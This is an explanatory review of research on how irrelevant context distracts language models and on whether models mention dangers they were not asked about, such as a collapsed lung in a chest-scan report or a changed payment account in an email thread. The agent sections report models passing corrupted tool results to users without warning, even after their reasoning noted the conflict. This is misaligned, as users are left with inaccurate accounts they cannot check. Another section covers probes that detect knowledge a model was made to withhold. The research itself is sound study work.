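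Removing hard distractors gave a clear extra benefit only at 27,000 tokens, when they made up 3% of the distracting text. This favours designing a search system to give the model fewer and better passages over removing some of the bad ones later.

### Contextual entrainment

Dilution is about losing relevant information, but irrelevant text also adds something of its own. Contextual entrainment is a model's tendency to give higher probability to tokens that appeared earlier in the input, relevant or not. For a token $w$, added text $c$ and question $q$, researchers can measure it as a change in log-probability:

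$$\Delta(w) = \log P(w \mid c, q) - \log P(w \mid q)$$

A positive value for a token in $c$ indicates entrainment. Niu and colleagues found tenfold to hundredfold increases after inserting a single random word, which correspond to changes of 2.3 to 4.6.

Entrainment is a kind of copying that requires only an earlier appearance of the token. Induction, a better-known kind, also requires a repeated cue. For example, a model that has read "A B" tends to continue a later "A" with "B".

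Niu and colleagues then looked for the attention heads responsible in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024. They attached an on-off switch to each head and trained the switches to favour the right answer over the distracting one, with a penalty for every head turned off. For questions about capital cities, this method picked out 36 heads. In one test, the statement "The capital city of Germany is Moscow" came before a question about the capital of Nigeria. "Berlin" and "Moscow" were the model's second and fourth most likely next tokens. With the 36 heads off, they dropped to 53rd and 68th.

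Across all the capital-city questions, the distracting token had an average rank of 1,757 without added text and 38 with it. Turning off the attention heads moved its average rank back to 1,290. The correct token ranked first throughout, so in this test entrainment strongly promoted wrong answers without making them the top prediction. Turning off the heads lowered scores by at most about three points on separate tests of arithmetic, spelling correction and translation.

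The search selected different heads for different relations, from 30 heads for countries' languages to 110 for companies' products. Niu and colleagues concluded that entrainment heads are task-specific, which would make them awkward to switch off in general use.

#### Heads shared across relations

Later work found much more overlap. Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, tested 19 kinds of relation, including capitals, colours, parts of objects and types of animal. Each prompt put a true statement before a parallel question, as in "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is". They measured the margin $M$, the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the distracting one, and defined the recovery from turning off a set of heads as

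$$R = \frac{M_{\text{heads off}} - M_{\text{distracted}}}{M_{\text{clean}} - M_{\text{distracted}}}$$

A recovery of 1 means the margin is back to where it was without the distractor. In Llama-3.1-8B, average recovery was 1.46 with a single set of 80 heads chosen using a mixture of relations, and 1.40 with sets chosen separately for each relation. Of the 80 heads in the single set, 75 also appeared in at least one of the separate sets.

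Heads chosen for one relation still worked best on that relation and next best on similar ones. But the shared set did less damage on prompts without a distractor. Zheng and Shi suggest that a search on one relation also picks up heads the model needs to answer that kind of question. Recoveries above 1 mean that the intervention did more than cancel the distractor's effect. The figures leave out about a quarter of the test prompts, because the distractor had too little effect on them or the model did not prefer the right answer to begin with.

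#### From words to sentences

*Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (Liu and Chu, 2026) measures entrainment for whole sentences by averaging the change in log-probability over their tokens. With "Paris is part of France" in the context, models became more likely to give that sentence as the answer to "Which country is Tokyo in?". Across six models, log-probability increased by an average of 2.02 per token, which multiplies a token's typical probability by about 7.5.

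Irrelevant text also affected the models' written answers. An unrelated true statement cut the accuracy of the base version of Llama-3.1-8B from 79.4% to 44.7%. The chat version's accuracy fell only from 79.2% to 73.0%.

Liu and Chu trained a separate set of switches for each of 16 relations, then selected the attention heads that at least half of the sets turned off. Switching off these shared heads, 2% to 4% of each model's total, reduced the average increase from 2.02 to 1.11. Accuracy rose by an average of 3.8 points with the distracting statement and fell by 2.3 without it. The size of that fall varied by model, reaching 8.7 points for the base version of Gemma-2-9B.

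#### Model size

Whether larger models copy more or less seems to depend on the text. In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested seven Cerebras-GPT models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters. They measured how much the added text increased the logit of the distracting word it contained. From the smallest model to the largest, this increase fell from 9.69 to 2.30 for false statements such as "The capital of Germany is Munich", but rose from 0.82 to 1.97 for random words. Both trends also appeared in Pythia, a second family of models.

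The researchers propose that larger models are better both at copying and at rejecting statements that conflict with what they have learned. A random word contains no claim to reject, so only the improvement in copying matters. They did not look inside the models to check this.

Both families date from 2023, and Liu and Chu found a somewhat different pattern in newer ones. Sentence-level entrainment generally fell as models got larger. For one set of opinion statements, it fell from 3.91 in the smallest Qwen3 model to 3.35 in the largest. But it rose slightly for false factual statements. The two papers measure different things, since a model can become less likely to answer "Munich" without becoming less likely to repeat the whole sentence.

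### The Intrusion Pathway, step by step

When the sentence "Computers are useful" comes before "The capital of Germany is", entrainment raises the logit of "Computers". That lowers the probability of "Berlin", because the probabilities have to add up to 1, but it doesn't explain why the logit of "Berlin" itself falls by 1.1. *The Intrusion Pathway* tries to trace this drop in five base models, the largest with about 8 billion parameters.

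Each layer of the model contains attention heads and a small network called an MLP, which processes each position separately. At the word "Germany", the MLPs add information the model has stored about the country. Kukreja and colleagues found that putting an irrelevant sentence first, such as the one about computers, left this information practically unchanged. The MLPs also add related information to the vectors for irrelevant words such as "Computers".

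Next, some heads copy material from the irrelevant sentence to the last position, the word "is", where the model makes its prediction. To check this, the researchers swapped the content at one earlier position while holding the attention weights fixed, and the heads' output shifted towards the new word. Part of the copying continued without a repeated cue, and some heads blended several words from the sentence.

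In the middle layers, other heads attend to text that looks like an answer to the question. When the added sentence contained the right answer, it received 19% to 27% of these heads' attention, compared with about 1% for unrelated filler. The heads attend very little to "Computers are useful", yet the logit of "Berlin" still falls.

#### Restoring the middle layers

Kukreja and colleagues then ran each model with and without the irrelevant text. In the run with the irrelevant text, they replaced the output of every attention head in the middle third of the layers, at the last position only, with that head's output from the run without it. This restored 41% to 90% of the lost logit in four of the models.

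In the fifth model, Qwen2.5-7B, a short irrelevant sentence raised the right answer's logit instead of lowering it. A longer passage did lower the logit, but the replacement did not help.

The replacement is too indiscriminate to use as a defence. When the added text was helpful, as in "Germany's capital city is Berlin", the replacement removed 45% to 87% of the benefit in the same four models. It also needs a clean run of the same question, and a user who could supply one would not need the repair.

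Blocking the same heads at the last position from attending to the irrelevant text raised the right answer's logit by at most 0.17. Most of the damage in these layers must therefore arrive indirectly. One possible route is through the question. Its words come after the irrelevant sentence, so earlier layers can mix some of that sentence into the vectors for those words.

#### Intrusion heads

To find a narrower target, the researchers scored each head on both how much it attended to the irrelevant text and how much its direct support for the right answer fell when that text was present. They call the highest-scoring heads intrusion heads, and most are in the last third of the layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the top 20 include none of the 36 entrainment heads that Niu and colleagues found for capital cities. The expected overlap by chance is only about 0.7 heads, so finding none rules out a large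 overlap but little more.

A head's output is the sum of a part $P$ from the irrelevant text and a part $U$ from everything else. In these heads, $P$ promotes words such as "Computers" but has little direct effect on "Berlin". Support for "Berlin" falls mainly because $U$ becomes weaker.

This looks like dilution, but the attention weights don't quite fit that explanation. In Llama and Mistral, nearly all of the weight that moved to the irrelevant text came from the start-of-text marker, not from the question. The largest loss of support in those models came from the last position, whose vector had probably already changed.

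Intrusion heads explain only part of the damage in most of the models. Replacing the outputs of the top 20 intrusion heads with their clean outputs, while leaving a short irrelevant sentence in the input, restored 18% of the lost logit in Mistral, 24% in Llama and 58% in Pythia. It restored 93% in GPT-2 XL, the oldest and smallest of the five models.

#### Masking about ten heads

The practical version of the repair needs no clean run. It stops about ten intrusion heads, roughly 1% of the total, from attending to the added text at the last position. The softmax then spreads their attention over the remaining text. If a head had been giving the added text a share $a$ of its attention, its output changes from $P + U$ to

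$$\frac{U}{1-a}$$

With $a = 0.2$, for instance, the contribution from the rest of the input grows by a quarter.

Kukreja and colleagues chose the heads using simple factual prompts, leaving out those most important for finding useful evidence. They then applied the same mask to four other tasks. The table shows how much of the accuracy lost to distractors came back. For comparison, the last column shows the recovery when they replaced the whole vector at the last position in one late layer with its value from a clean run.

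| Task | About ten heads masked | Twenty heads masked | Clean vector at the last position |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-DC (arithmetic with added quantities) | 57.3% | 28.8% | 96.7% |
| GSM-IC (arithmetic with one added sentence) | 58.5% | 27.8% | 108.8% |
| HotpotQA (questions combining two passages) | 48.5% | 29.5% | 85.5% |
| PubMedQA (questions about medical abstracts) | 63.3% | 35.9% | 99.3% |
| Average | 56.9% | 30.5% | 97.6% |

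Masking twenty heads worked less well because the larger set included some that also retrieve useful evidence.

Recovery varied widely around the 57% average. With eight extra paragraphs on HotpotQA, the ten-head mask raised accuracy by 20 to 34 points in all four models. With four extra paragraphs, it didn't improve Llama's accuracy and lowered Qwen's by four points. Pythia answered one set of medical questions slightly better with an irrelevant abstract than without it, and the mask cut its accuracy there from 66% to 57%. The paper's appendix gives a lower recovery for PubMedQA, 45%, averaged over every condition in which distractors had reduced accuracy. Using that figure would lower the overall average to about 52%.

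Masking the intrusion heads does much less harm than restoring the middle layers. When the added sentence contained the right answer, masking 20 intrusion heads caused a relative reduction of about 2% or less in that answer's probability, compared with 7% to 17% for masking heads that specialise in retrieval.

But someone still has to tell the system which text to block. When a prompt contained both a useful and an irrelevant sentence, blocking both made the right answer less likely in Llama, Mistral and Qwen. The mask doesn't judge relevance, which is the hard part of filtering text without losing sensitivity.

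It is also unclear why the mask works so well on the longer tasks. On short factual prompts in Llama, irrelevant sentences lowered the right answer's logit by 1.45, and masking ten heads raised it by only about 0.01. The heads may matter more when the distractors resemble the evidence, as they do in most of the four tasks.

### Where the explanations fall short

Most of this evidence comes from models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, and much of it from base models. Kukreja and colleagues found that replacing the vector at the last position also worked in models of up to 72 billion parameters, but they tested the ten-head mask only on models of 7 to 8 billion.

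The prompts are mostly short factual statements with one-word answers, which make logits easy to compare but are not much like a long conversation or a folder of documents. Dilution, for example, should get steadily worse as irrelevant text accumulates, but in the factual prompts of *The Intrusion Pathway*, the damage levelled off after about 50 tokens.

Copying also can't easily explain the effect of the pseudo-words that Zhang and colleagues used. A string such as "cfkywa" shares nothing with the question and is not a plausible answer, so making it more likely should not turn "Liverpool" into "Napoli". Dilution might contribute when there are 10,000 tokens of such strings, but ten tokens also had a measurable effect. The strings could also weaken the support that the answer gets from the question, as in the intrusion heads, which would not require any overlap in wording. Researchers could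 look for this weakening in gpt-oss-120b, whose parameters are public, but outsiders cannot do the same for the closed GPT, Grok and Gemini models in that study.

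## Do models report important things they were not asked about?

In the distraction experiments, the added text should not have changed the model's answer. But some content matters even though the user didn't ask about it, such as the notice in the email thread that a supplier's payment account has changed, and a model that doesn't mention it has made a mistake. Psychologists have studied a similar mistake in people, called inattentional blindness, for decades, and researchers have borrowed their methods to test models.

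### Inattentional blindness in people

In the best-known experiment, which Simons and Chabris published in 1999, people watched a video and counted how often the players in white shirts passed a basketball. A person in a gorilla suit walked through the scene for five seconds, and about half of the viewers did not report it. Expertise only partly prevents such misses. In a later study that Shin cites, radiologists searched chest scans for lung nodules, small growths that can be cancerous. One of the scans contained an image of a gorilla the size of a matchbook, and 83% of the radiologists did not report it, many after looking straight at it.

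Studies of inattentional blindness ask people whether they noticed anything unusual. Nartker, Zhou and Firestone (2024), in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, suspected that some people answer "no" out of caution. In their first experiment, people judged which arm of a cross was longer, and on the fourth trial a red line appeared to one side. About 29% said they had noticed nothing unusual, but 63.6% of them correctly guessed which side the line was on, against 50% by chance. Later experiments found that such people also guessed colour and shape better than chance. The experiments had more than 25,000 participants in total. Each person was shown only one unexpected object, so the results describe groups and cannot show that a particular person saw it.

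The researchers also separated people's ability to detect the object from their willingness to say so. Let $H$ be the share who report something when an object is there, $F$ the share who report something when it isn't, and $z$ the function that turns a share into a position on the normal curve. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

where $d'$ measures sensitivity and a positive $c$ means a leaning towards "no". In the last experiment, $H$ was 71% and $F$ was 7%, which gives a $d'$ of 2.0 and a $c$ of 0.45. People were fairly sensitive but held back. A model's silence raises the same question, since it could come from a failure to pick up the content or from a tendency to leave it out.

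### A nodule and a collapsed lung

Shin gave models 64 short descriptions of chest scans. Each combined one of eight lung nodules with one of eight dangerous findings, such as a tension pneumothorax (a collapsed lung that can quickly become fatal) or free air under the diaphragm. The focused instruction was to provide "a detailed work-up of the nodule", the strict one was to report only the nodule and mention nothing else, and the open one was to report all clinically significant findings. An omission counts only if the model reports that finding under the open instruction.

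The table shows how often each model reported the dangerous finding. The last two columns come from a separate test, in which the models could report a yellow star on a chest image.

| Model | Focused | Strict | Open | Star, while counting ribs | Star, when describing everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8% | 0% | about 100% | 0% | 96% |
| GPT-4o mini | 9% | 0% | about 100% | 0% | 79% |
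| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48% | 0% | about 100% | 54% | 88% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53% | 0% | about 100% | 50% | 79% |

The focused rates are probably somewhat too low, because the two language models that judged the responses read only the first 1,500 characters of each. They would have counted a warning near the end of a longer work-up as an omission. Three weeks later, Shin repeated the focused test with judges who read whole responses, and the two OpenAI models reported the finding 19% to 20% of the time, though the models may also have changed by then. Even at these higher rates, they left out about four in five dangerous findings, even though they completed the assigned nodule work-up in about nine cases out of ten.

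The 64 descriptions also recombine the same 16 parts, so they provide less evidence than 64 independent descriptions would. Allowing for this, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0% to 23% for GPT-4o and from 33% to 73% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The difference between the two companies' models is therefore much better established than any single percentage.

Models omitted less in a parallel set of 36 driving scenarios. When Shin asked for the status of the vehicle in front, the four models mentioned a second hazard, such as a child entering the road, in 58% to 97% of cases. Under the strict instruction, they still did so in 8% to 33%. Shin attributes the difference between the two sets to how conspicuous the hazards are and how demanding the task is. The sets differ in both respects and in the wording of the request, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

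### Counting ribs

The image test is closer to the gorilla experiments. Shin placed a yellow star or a faint disc over the lung in 12 chest images and asked models either to count the pairs of ribs or to describe everything they saw, "including anything unexpected or artificial". GPT-4o never mentioned the star while counting ribs, but mentioned it in nearly every open description. The disc gave a similar pattern. While counting ribs, neither OpenAI model reported it, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported it most often, 70% of the time.

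The open instruction contains a strong hint, which could have led models to report objects that were not there. Shin tested this with unaltered images and found that GPT-4o reported an artificial object in 36% of them, and the Claude models in 0% to 18%. Sensitivity corrected for these false alarms ($d'$) was still well above zero in every model, ranging from 1.4 for GPT-4o to 2.3 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The models could therefore detect the objects, though GPT-4o's 96% overstates its ability to do so.

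Two of the 12 images were duplicates and two others were not X-rays, but leaving them out did not change the pattern. A more basic limitation is that a yellow star is not a medical danger, and somebody who wants a rib count may not care about it. Shin also tried real X-rays in a pilot, where one model mentioned an enlarged heart in its open description but omitted it when counting ribs. The pilot did not give a reliable rate because the judges disagreed too often and the models refused too many requests.

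### The flagship model that resisted

Shin repeated the text test on three larger models, using 24 of the scenarios. GPT-5 never reported the dangerous finding under either the focused or the strict instruction, but many of its responses were empty because its reasoning had used up the token limit. That left only nine usable comparisons for the focused instruction and 21 for the strict one. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported the finding in at most 9% of cases.

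Claude Opus 4.8 was the exception, reporting the danger in 83% to 96% of cases. One of its responses referred to "a critical finding that I can't ethically ignore despite the nodule-only request". Shin then wrote a harsher instruction, forbidding any other finding or safety caveat and warning that mentioning one would count as failure. Opus 4.8 still reported the danger in 96% of cases.

Neither size nor reasoning explains these results. GPT-4o omitted as much as its smaller version did, and GPT-5 is a reasoning model. Shin suggests that developers give different weight to following instructions and to reporting dangers during training, but did not test this. The study has a single author. Newer models have since replaced even the flagships, so the rates are a poor guide to current systems. They are better evidence that two capable models from the same period can behave in opposite ways on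 the same input.

### Is the omission just obedience?

A model that is asked about a nodule and writes only about the nodule has arguably done its job. Shin replies that instructions narrow attention in both models and people, so obedience is part of the explanation for what they miss, not an alternative to it. Viewers miss the gorilla because they were told to count passes. In a clinical example, 11 of 12 ophthalmologists missed signs of iron toxicity when asked whether the patient had a melanoma.

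The parallel with the gorilla studies is weaker than this suggests, because the experimenters in those studies asked people afterwards whether they had seen anything unusual, and many said no. Shin's models were asked no follow-up question. Given their near-perfect results under the open instruction, they would probably have named the collapsed lung if someone had asked. The experiment shows that models report selectively, not that they fail to notice the finding. Either way, a doctor who reads only the work-up won't learn about the patient's collapsed lung. Shin also argues that obedience makes the problem worse, because a model that follows a badly framed request more faithfully will leave out the danger more reliably.

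The strength of the objection depends on the instruction. "Report only the nodule; do not mention anything else" is an explicit ban, so the four models' 0% mostly measures compliance. Whether a model should break such a ban is a separate question. A doctor who types it would probably still want to know about a collapsed lung. But a hospital might run a different program for each kind of finding, and a model that ignored its limits would then produce duplicate alerts.

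The focused instruction does not forbid mentioning other findings. A model can describe a nodule in detail and still add a sentence about a collapsed lung, and the Claude models did so about half the time. This case matches the payment notice in the email thread, where a short mention takes little space and leaving it out could do a lot of harm.

Another of Shin's experiments suggests that brevity is part of the cause. In 24 scenarios, the models received between zero and three specific questions about the nodule. With no questions, they always reported the dangerous finding, and their responses averaged 1,770 characters. With one question, the average response shrank to 189 characters and reporting fell almost to zero. With three questions, responses averaged 1,046 characters, and Claude Haiku 4.5 reported the danger in 88% of cases. The OpenAI models stayed at zero even with three questions,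 so short answers can't be the whole explanation for them.

### Adding a second model as critic

Shin also tested a remedy. GPT-4o mini wrote focused reports on 24 scenarios and left out the dangerous finding every time. Shin then gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 each report and the original scan description, with instructions to flag any critical finding the report had omitted, and it flagged all 24.

The critic's instructions amount to the open request, under which Sonnet 4.6 already reported nearly everything, so this result is less surprising than it sounds. The test shows that a second pass with a broader question works, and that the first model's narrow report doesn't mislead the critic. It doesn't show that a critic can find dangers a model would miss when asked openly.

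A critic that raised an alert on every scan would also have scored 100%, so Shin tested the actual critic on 24 matching scenarios without a second danger. It raised three false alerts (12%). In one, it disputed the recommended follow-up for the nodule, and in the other two, it objected that the report left out normal or unchanged findings. It did not invent an acute condition in any of them.

Even so, false alerts could outnumber real ones where dangers are rare. If 20 of 1,000 scans contained a dangerous second finding and the critic caught them all, a 12% false-alert rate on the other 980 would produce about 118 false alerts, so roughly six in seven alerts would be false. The actual false-alert rate could be much lower or higher, since the estimate rests on three alerts in 24 scenarios.

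### MixRea and overlooked cues

*MixRea* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also starts from inattentional blindness but tests something different, using 2,246 multiple-choice questions about short stories. Each story contains a cue that the question does not mention, and each option combines two events. The correct option fits both the question and the cue. Of the other three, one fits the question but contradicts the cue, one fits the cue but gets the question wrong, and one fits the question and adds something unrelated.

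The best of the 21 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 67.9% of the questions correctly, where guessing would give 25%. Cai and colleagues emphasise consistency, the share of stories for which a model gets every question right. Gemini's was 42.8%, which they present as a sign of widespread inattentional blindness. But the stories have 3.34 questions each on average, and a model that got each question right with a probability of 67.9%, independently of the others, would get every question right in only about 27% of stories ($0.679^{3.34} \approx 0.27$). Gemini's consistency is therefore low because ordinary errors on individual questions add up, and those errors were more concentrated in certain stories than chance would produce.

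A more direct measure is how often models chose the option that leaves the cue out, which ranged from 9% to 20%. Gemini chose that option 9.4% of the time. The published scores imply that it more often drew the wrong conclusion from the cue, choosing the option that contradicts it about 14% of the time.

Cai and colleagues also rewrote the questions to state the cue openly. Models did better than with the hidden cue but still clearly worse than on questions with only one thing to work out, so part of the difficulty is combining two pieces of information. Cai and colleagues then prompted ten models to write and answer questions about individual sentences of the story before choosing an answer, which raised accuracy by 0.9 to 5.3 points.

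MixRea measures whether a model uses a cue when the answer options point to it. A good score therefore does not show that a model would mention the payment notice in the email thread, where nothing in the request points to it.

### Corrupted tool results

Agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks, often get search results or calculations that conflict with what they can work out for themselves. These results are not incidental, because the agent requested them, but the user would want to hear about the conflict even without having asked. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested 14 models by secretly changing what their tools returned. In web searches, they replaced the right answer with a plausible wrong one, such as a former German chancellor in place of the current one. In calculations, they multiplied or divided the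 number by up to two, and reversed its sign in half of the problems.

The agents passed on the false content in 68.0% of the search runs and 35.5% of the calculation runs. Some of this is reasonable, since people use search tools to find information that a model lacks. But the agents adopted 56.4% of the false search results on questions they could answer correctly without a tool. Without a tool, all 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several changed their answer to Albert II after a corrupted search.

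Among the answers that adopted false content in these two settings, 4.2% warned the user. Most of those warnings came from one model, Muse Glimmer 30B, which warned the user in about half of its affected search runs. Without that model, the rate was 1.5%.

Many of the models had written about the problem in their reasoning. The next table covers only runs where the model adopted the false content.

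| Model | Reasoning mentions a conflict: search | Calculation | Reasoning contains the right value: search | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Think | 50% | 88% | 18% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B-Think | 59% | 96% | 29% | 64% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 9% | 14% | 6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 15% | 4% | 8% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 63% | 67% | 7% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 18% | 60% | 19% | 20% |

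In almost two-thirds of the calculation runs where the larger Qwen model gave the user the wrong result, it had already written the correct one in its reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's reasoning summaries mentioned a conflict in 63% of the search runs, but none of the answers in those runs contained a warning. The low figures for GPT are harder to interpret because OpenAI, like Google, provides only summaries of the reasoning, which may leave out passing doubts. Qwen's full reasoning is available.

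Models seem much more likely to adopt a false number when it comes from a tool than when it comes from the user. In a comparison of six models, agents adopted 40.2% of the false results that came from the calculation tool, but only 1.8% when the user supplied the same outputs. The two set-ups also differ in whether the model has access to a tool, so the source alone may not explain the gap. Still, the models could clearly reject most of these numbers in some circumstances.

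Asking models to disclose conflicts only slightly reduced how often they adopted the false results, from 75.4% to 72.0% in searches and from 40.2% to 38.6% in calculations. Telling them to check conflicting results with further tool calls reduced adoption in calculations more, to 30.4%.

Yang and colleagues also ran the search test on a few frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.8, and each adopted about half of the plausible false answers. The model that reported a collapsed lung was therefore much less reliable at rejecting a bad search result. A model can recognize a described danger from the text alone, but it has to compare a false search result with something else to tell that it is false.

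### Do models encode more than they report?

When a model leaves something out, the information may still be present in its activations. Yang and colleagues trained probes on the activations of three open-weight models to tell correct calculation results from corrupted ones. The probes separated the two almost perfectly, with scores of at least 0.993, even though the models often accepted both kinds of result. The task was fairly easy, because half of the corrupted numbers had the wrong sign.

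Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, looked for information that models were deliberately withholding. The method copies a police technique in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys and watches for a stronger reaction to the true one. The model sees a question with several candidate answers, and its activations indicate which one it recognises. Across eight models, this identified known answers with 70% to 87% accuracy, compared with 25% by chance. The answers could still be read from the activations when prompts or training made a model hide them. When researchers had removed the knowledge, the score fell to the level for questions the model had never been able to answer. This study is the closest match to the strict instruction in the nodule test, under which a model keeps quiet about something it can report.

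*Structured but Silent* (2026) compares probes on Llama-3.1-8B with the model's own answers when it is asked directly to classify requests by the capabilities they call for. The probes got all three parts of the classification right for 94.0% of requests, compared with 68.0% for the model when it had four examples in its prompt.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you*, tested whether Qwen3.8-27B can predict which words a reader will stress. A probe on the model's vectors scored 66.7%, while the model itself scored 58.6% without examples and 62.0% with 500. But giving every word its most common label also scores 62.0%. A probe on the vectors before they include any context scores 62.9%, so context adds only about four points to the probe's accuracy.

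These comparisons favour the probe, because it learns the labelling scheme from training data that the model answering the question mostly lacks. The way researchers test the output matters as well. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, took 50 questions and calculated the average difference between a model's vectors for right answers, $h(Q_i, A_i^+)$, and for wrong ones, $h(Q_i, w)$:

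$$\bar{d} = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50}\left[h(Q_i, A_i^+) - \frac{1}{|W_i|}\sum_{w \in W_i} h(Q_i, w)\right]$$

Here $W_i$ is the set of wrong answers to question $i$. They then chose the answer to each new question whose vector pointed furthest in this direction. This raised Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy on school science questions from 48% to 80%, suggesting that the model contained far more knowledge than its output showed.

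The 48% came from a weak test of the output, however, which scored each answer by the average probability of its words without showing the model the alternatives. The advantage also disappeared when a model wrote its own answers. The researchers had a model write five answers to each trivia question and used the direction from the science questions to pick one. The chosen answers were right 35.3% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the model's default answers and 46.7% for a perfect choice among the five. Armstrong and colleagues blame the difference in format, because the direction came from short exam-style answers and the model's own were longer and more varied.

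Some of what a probe finds may also show in the model's output. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, studied probes that predict whether a model's output is wrong. Across 14 models, controlling for the model's confidence in its output removed an average of 60.3% of the signal, so most of what the probes detected was already visible from outside the model, though a substantial part was not.

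*Knowing Without Naming* (2026) found that probes on a model's activations predicted which questions it would fail with scores of 0.58 to 0.72. The failure rate of five other models on the same question was a better predictor, with scores of 0.86 to 0.93. The probes may therefore detect only that a question is hard for models in general. Such a probe would still be useful for flagging likely failures, because it needs only one model and one pass through the text, but it would not show that the activations contain information specific to that model's failures.

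## Do training objectives make models notice content they were not asked about?

Shin suspected that differences in training explain why some models mentioned the second danger in a scan without being asked and others didn't. Each of the usual training stages has an objective, a number that training pushes up or down. None of these objectives directly rewards noticing, so any effect on how a model treats incidental content is a by-product.

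### Predicting the next token

In pretraining, the model adjusts its parameters $\theta$ to reduce the average loss over a text of $T$ tokens:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

The loss on each token $x_t$ is higher when the model gave that token a lower probability. Raising the probability of the right token from 1% to 10% reduces the loss on that token by 2.3 nats. If an unusual surname appears in the first paragraph of a news story, it will probably come up again, so a model can usually lower its loss by raising the probability of every name that has already appeared, without determining whether the earlier mention is relevant. This may well be how contextual entrainment arises.

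For a perfect predictor, more context can never raise the expected loss. If $X$ is the next token, $Y$ the nearby text and $Z$ anything further back, then the uncertainty $H$ about $X$ satisfies

$$H(X \mid Y, Z) \le H(X \mid Y)$$

with equality only when $Z$ adds no information about $X$. The objective therefore favours using anything that helps, however slightly. It would also have a perfect predictor ignore a page of random letters, but real models are imperfect and get little practice at this. People rarely write a page of gibberish and follow it with an exam question. A model that treats earlier text as relevant will be right most of the time in training. This is an argument from the formula, not an experimental result.

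One experiment shows that models are sensitive to content they were not asked about even before post-training. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, gave 13 versions of open models multiple-choice questions with one extra line in front. Even the line "One of the listed options is B", which recommends nothing, made B a more likely answer in every version, including the base models. In the base models, saying that a notoriously unreliable stranger had picked B had about the same effect as the bare mention, while a professor's endorsement had a somewhat larger effect.

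Next-token prediction rewards a model for mentioning incidental content only where the original writer would have mentioned it. A base model continuing a full radiology report should mention a collapsed lung because radiologists do, but that reason doesn't apply when it is continuing a table of nodule measurements.

### Answers, ratings and checkable rewards

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same kind of loss, but usually counts only the tokens of the example answer $y$ and not those of the prompt $x$:

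$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

Suppose the training data include an email thread about a product launch that also mentions a change of payment account. If the example summary gives the launch date but leaves out the account change, any probability the model puts on mentioning the change raises its loss. If the summary includes the change, the same loss function trains the model to mention it. The effect depends on what the people or models writing the examples chose to include, and a writer concentrating on the question may never have noticed the account change.

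Preference training works from pairs of answers. A common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to input $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is that probability before this training stage, $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is a scaling factor. The loss falls when the preferred answer's probability increases more, relative to its starting value, than the rejected answer's does.

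Whether preference training favours an extra warning depends on how answers are rated. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), a report on a family of fully open models, describes a typical procedure in which GPT-4o rated answers from a pool of 20 models for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction-following. The answer with the highest average rating became the preferred one, and the rejected one was drawn from the rest.

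Suppose a summary without the payment notice scores 4, 5, 4 and 5 out of five on those qualities, an average of 4.5. A summary with the notice might gain a point for helpfulness and another for honesty, but lose one for straying from the request. It would average 4.75 and win. If the judge took off two points for straying, the summaries would tie. If no model in the pool had mentioned the notice, the judge could not have rewarded any summary for including it.

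In reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, the OLMo 2 models earned a reward on a maths problem only if their answer was correct. Two correct solutions therefore earned the same reward, even if one also pointed out a danger elsewhere in the prompt. This stage also penalised the model for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour, so an existing habit of giving warnings might survive because nothing discouraged it. Checkable rewards could encourage a model to notice easily missed details if the correct answer depended on them, but those details would then no longer be incidental.

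These arguments about incentives suggest that the later stages of training will often favour sticking to the question. But the same training objectives could produce a model that volunteers warnings if the examples included them or raters favoured them.

### How sensitivity changes during training

Zhang and colleagues, who ran the pseudo-word experiments, also tracked how their effect changed over the training of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, whose developer has released copies saved throughout training. They again measured instability (the average size of the change per question) and worst-tail degradation (the average loss on the worst-hit tenth).

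Both measures emerged gradually during pretraining, as the model got better at the questions. They then jumped at the start of midtraining, a short stage with a different mix of data, before settling at lower values. Supervised fine-tuning changed the model's score only modestly but made it much less stable. DPO improved the score and raised both measures again. Zhang and colleagues do not discuss how the final stage, reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, affected either measure.

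Part of the rise in pretraining is probably unavoidable. A model that assigns 25% to each of four options can lose at most 25 points on any question, and it can lose more once it has learned the answers. This can't easily explain the jump during supervised fine-tuning, when the score barely moved.

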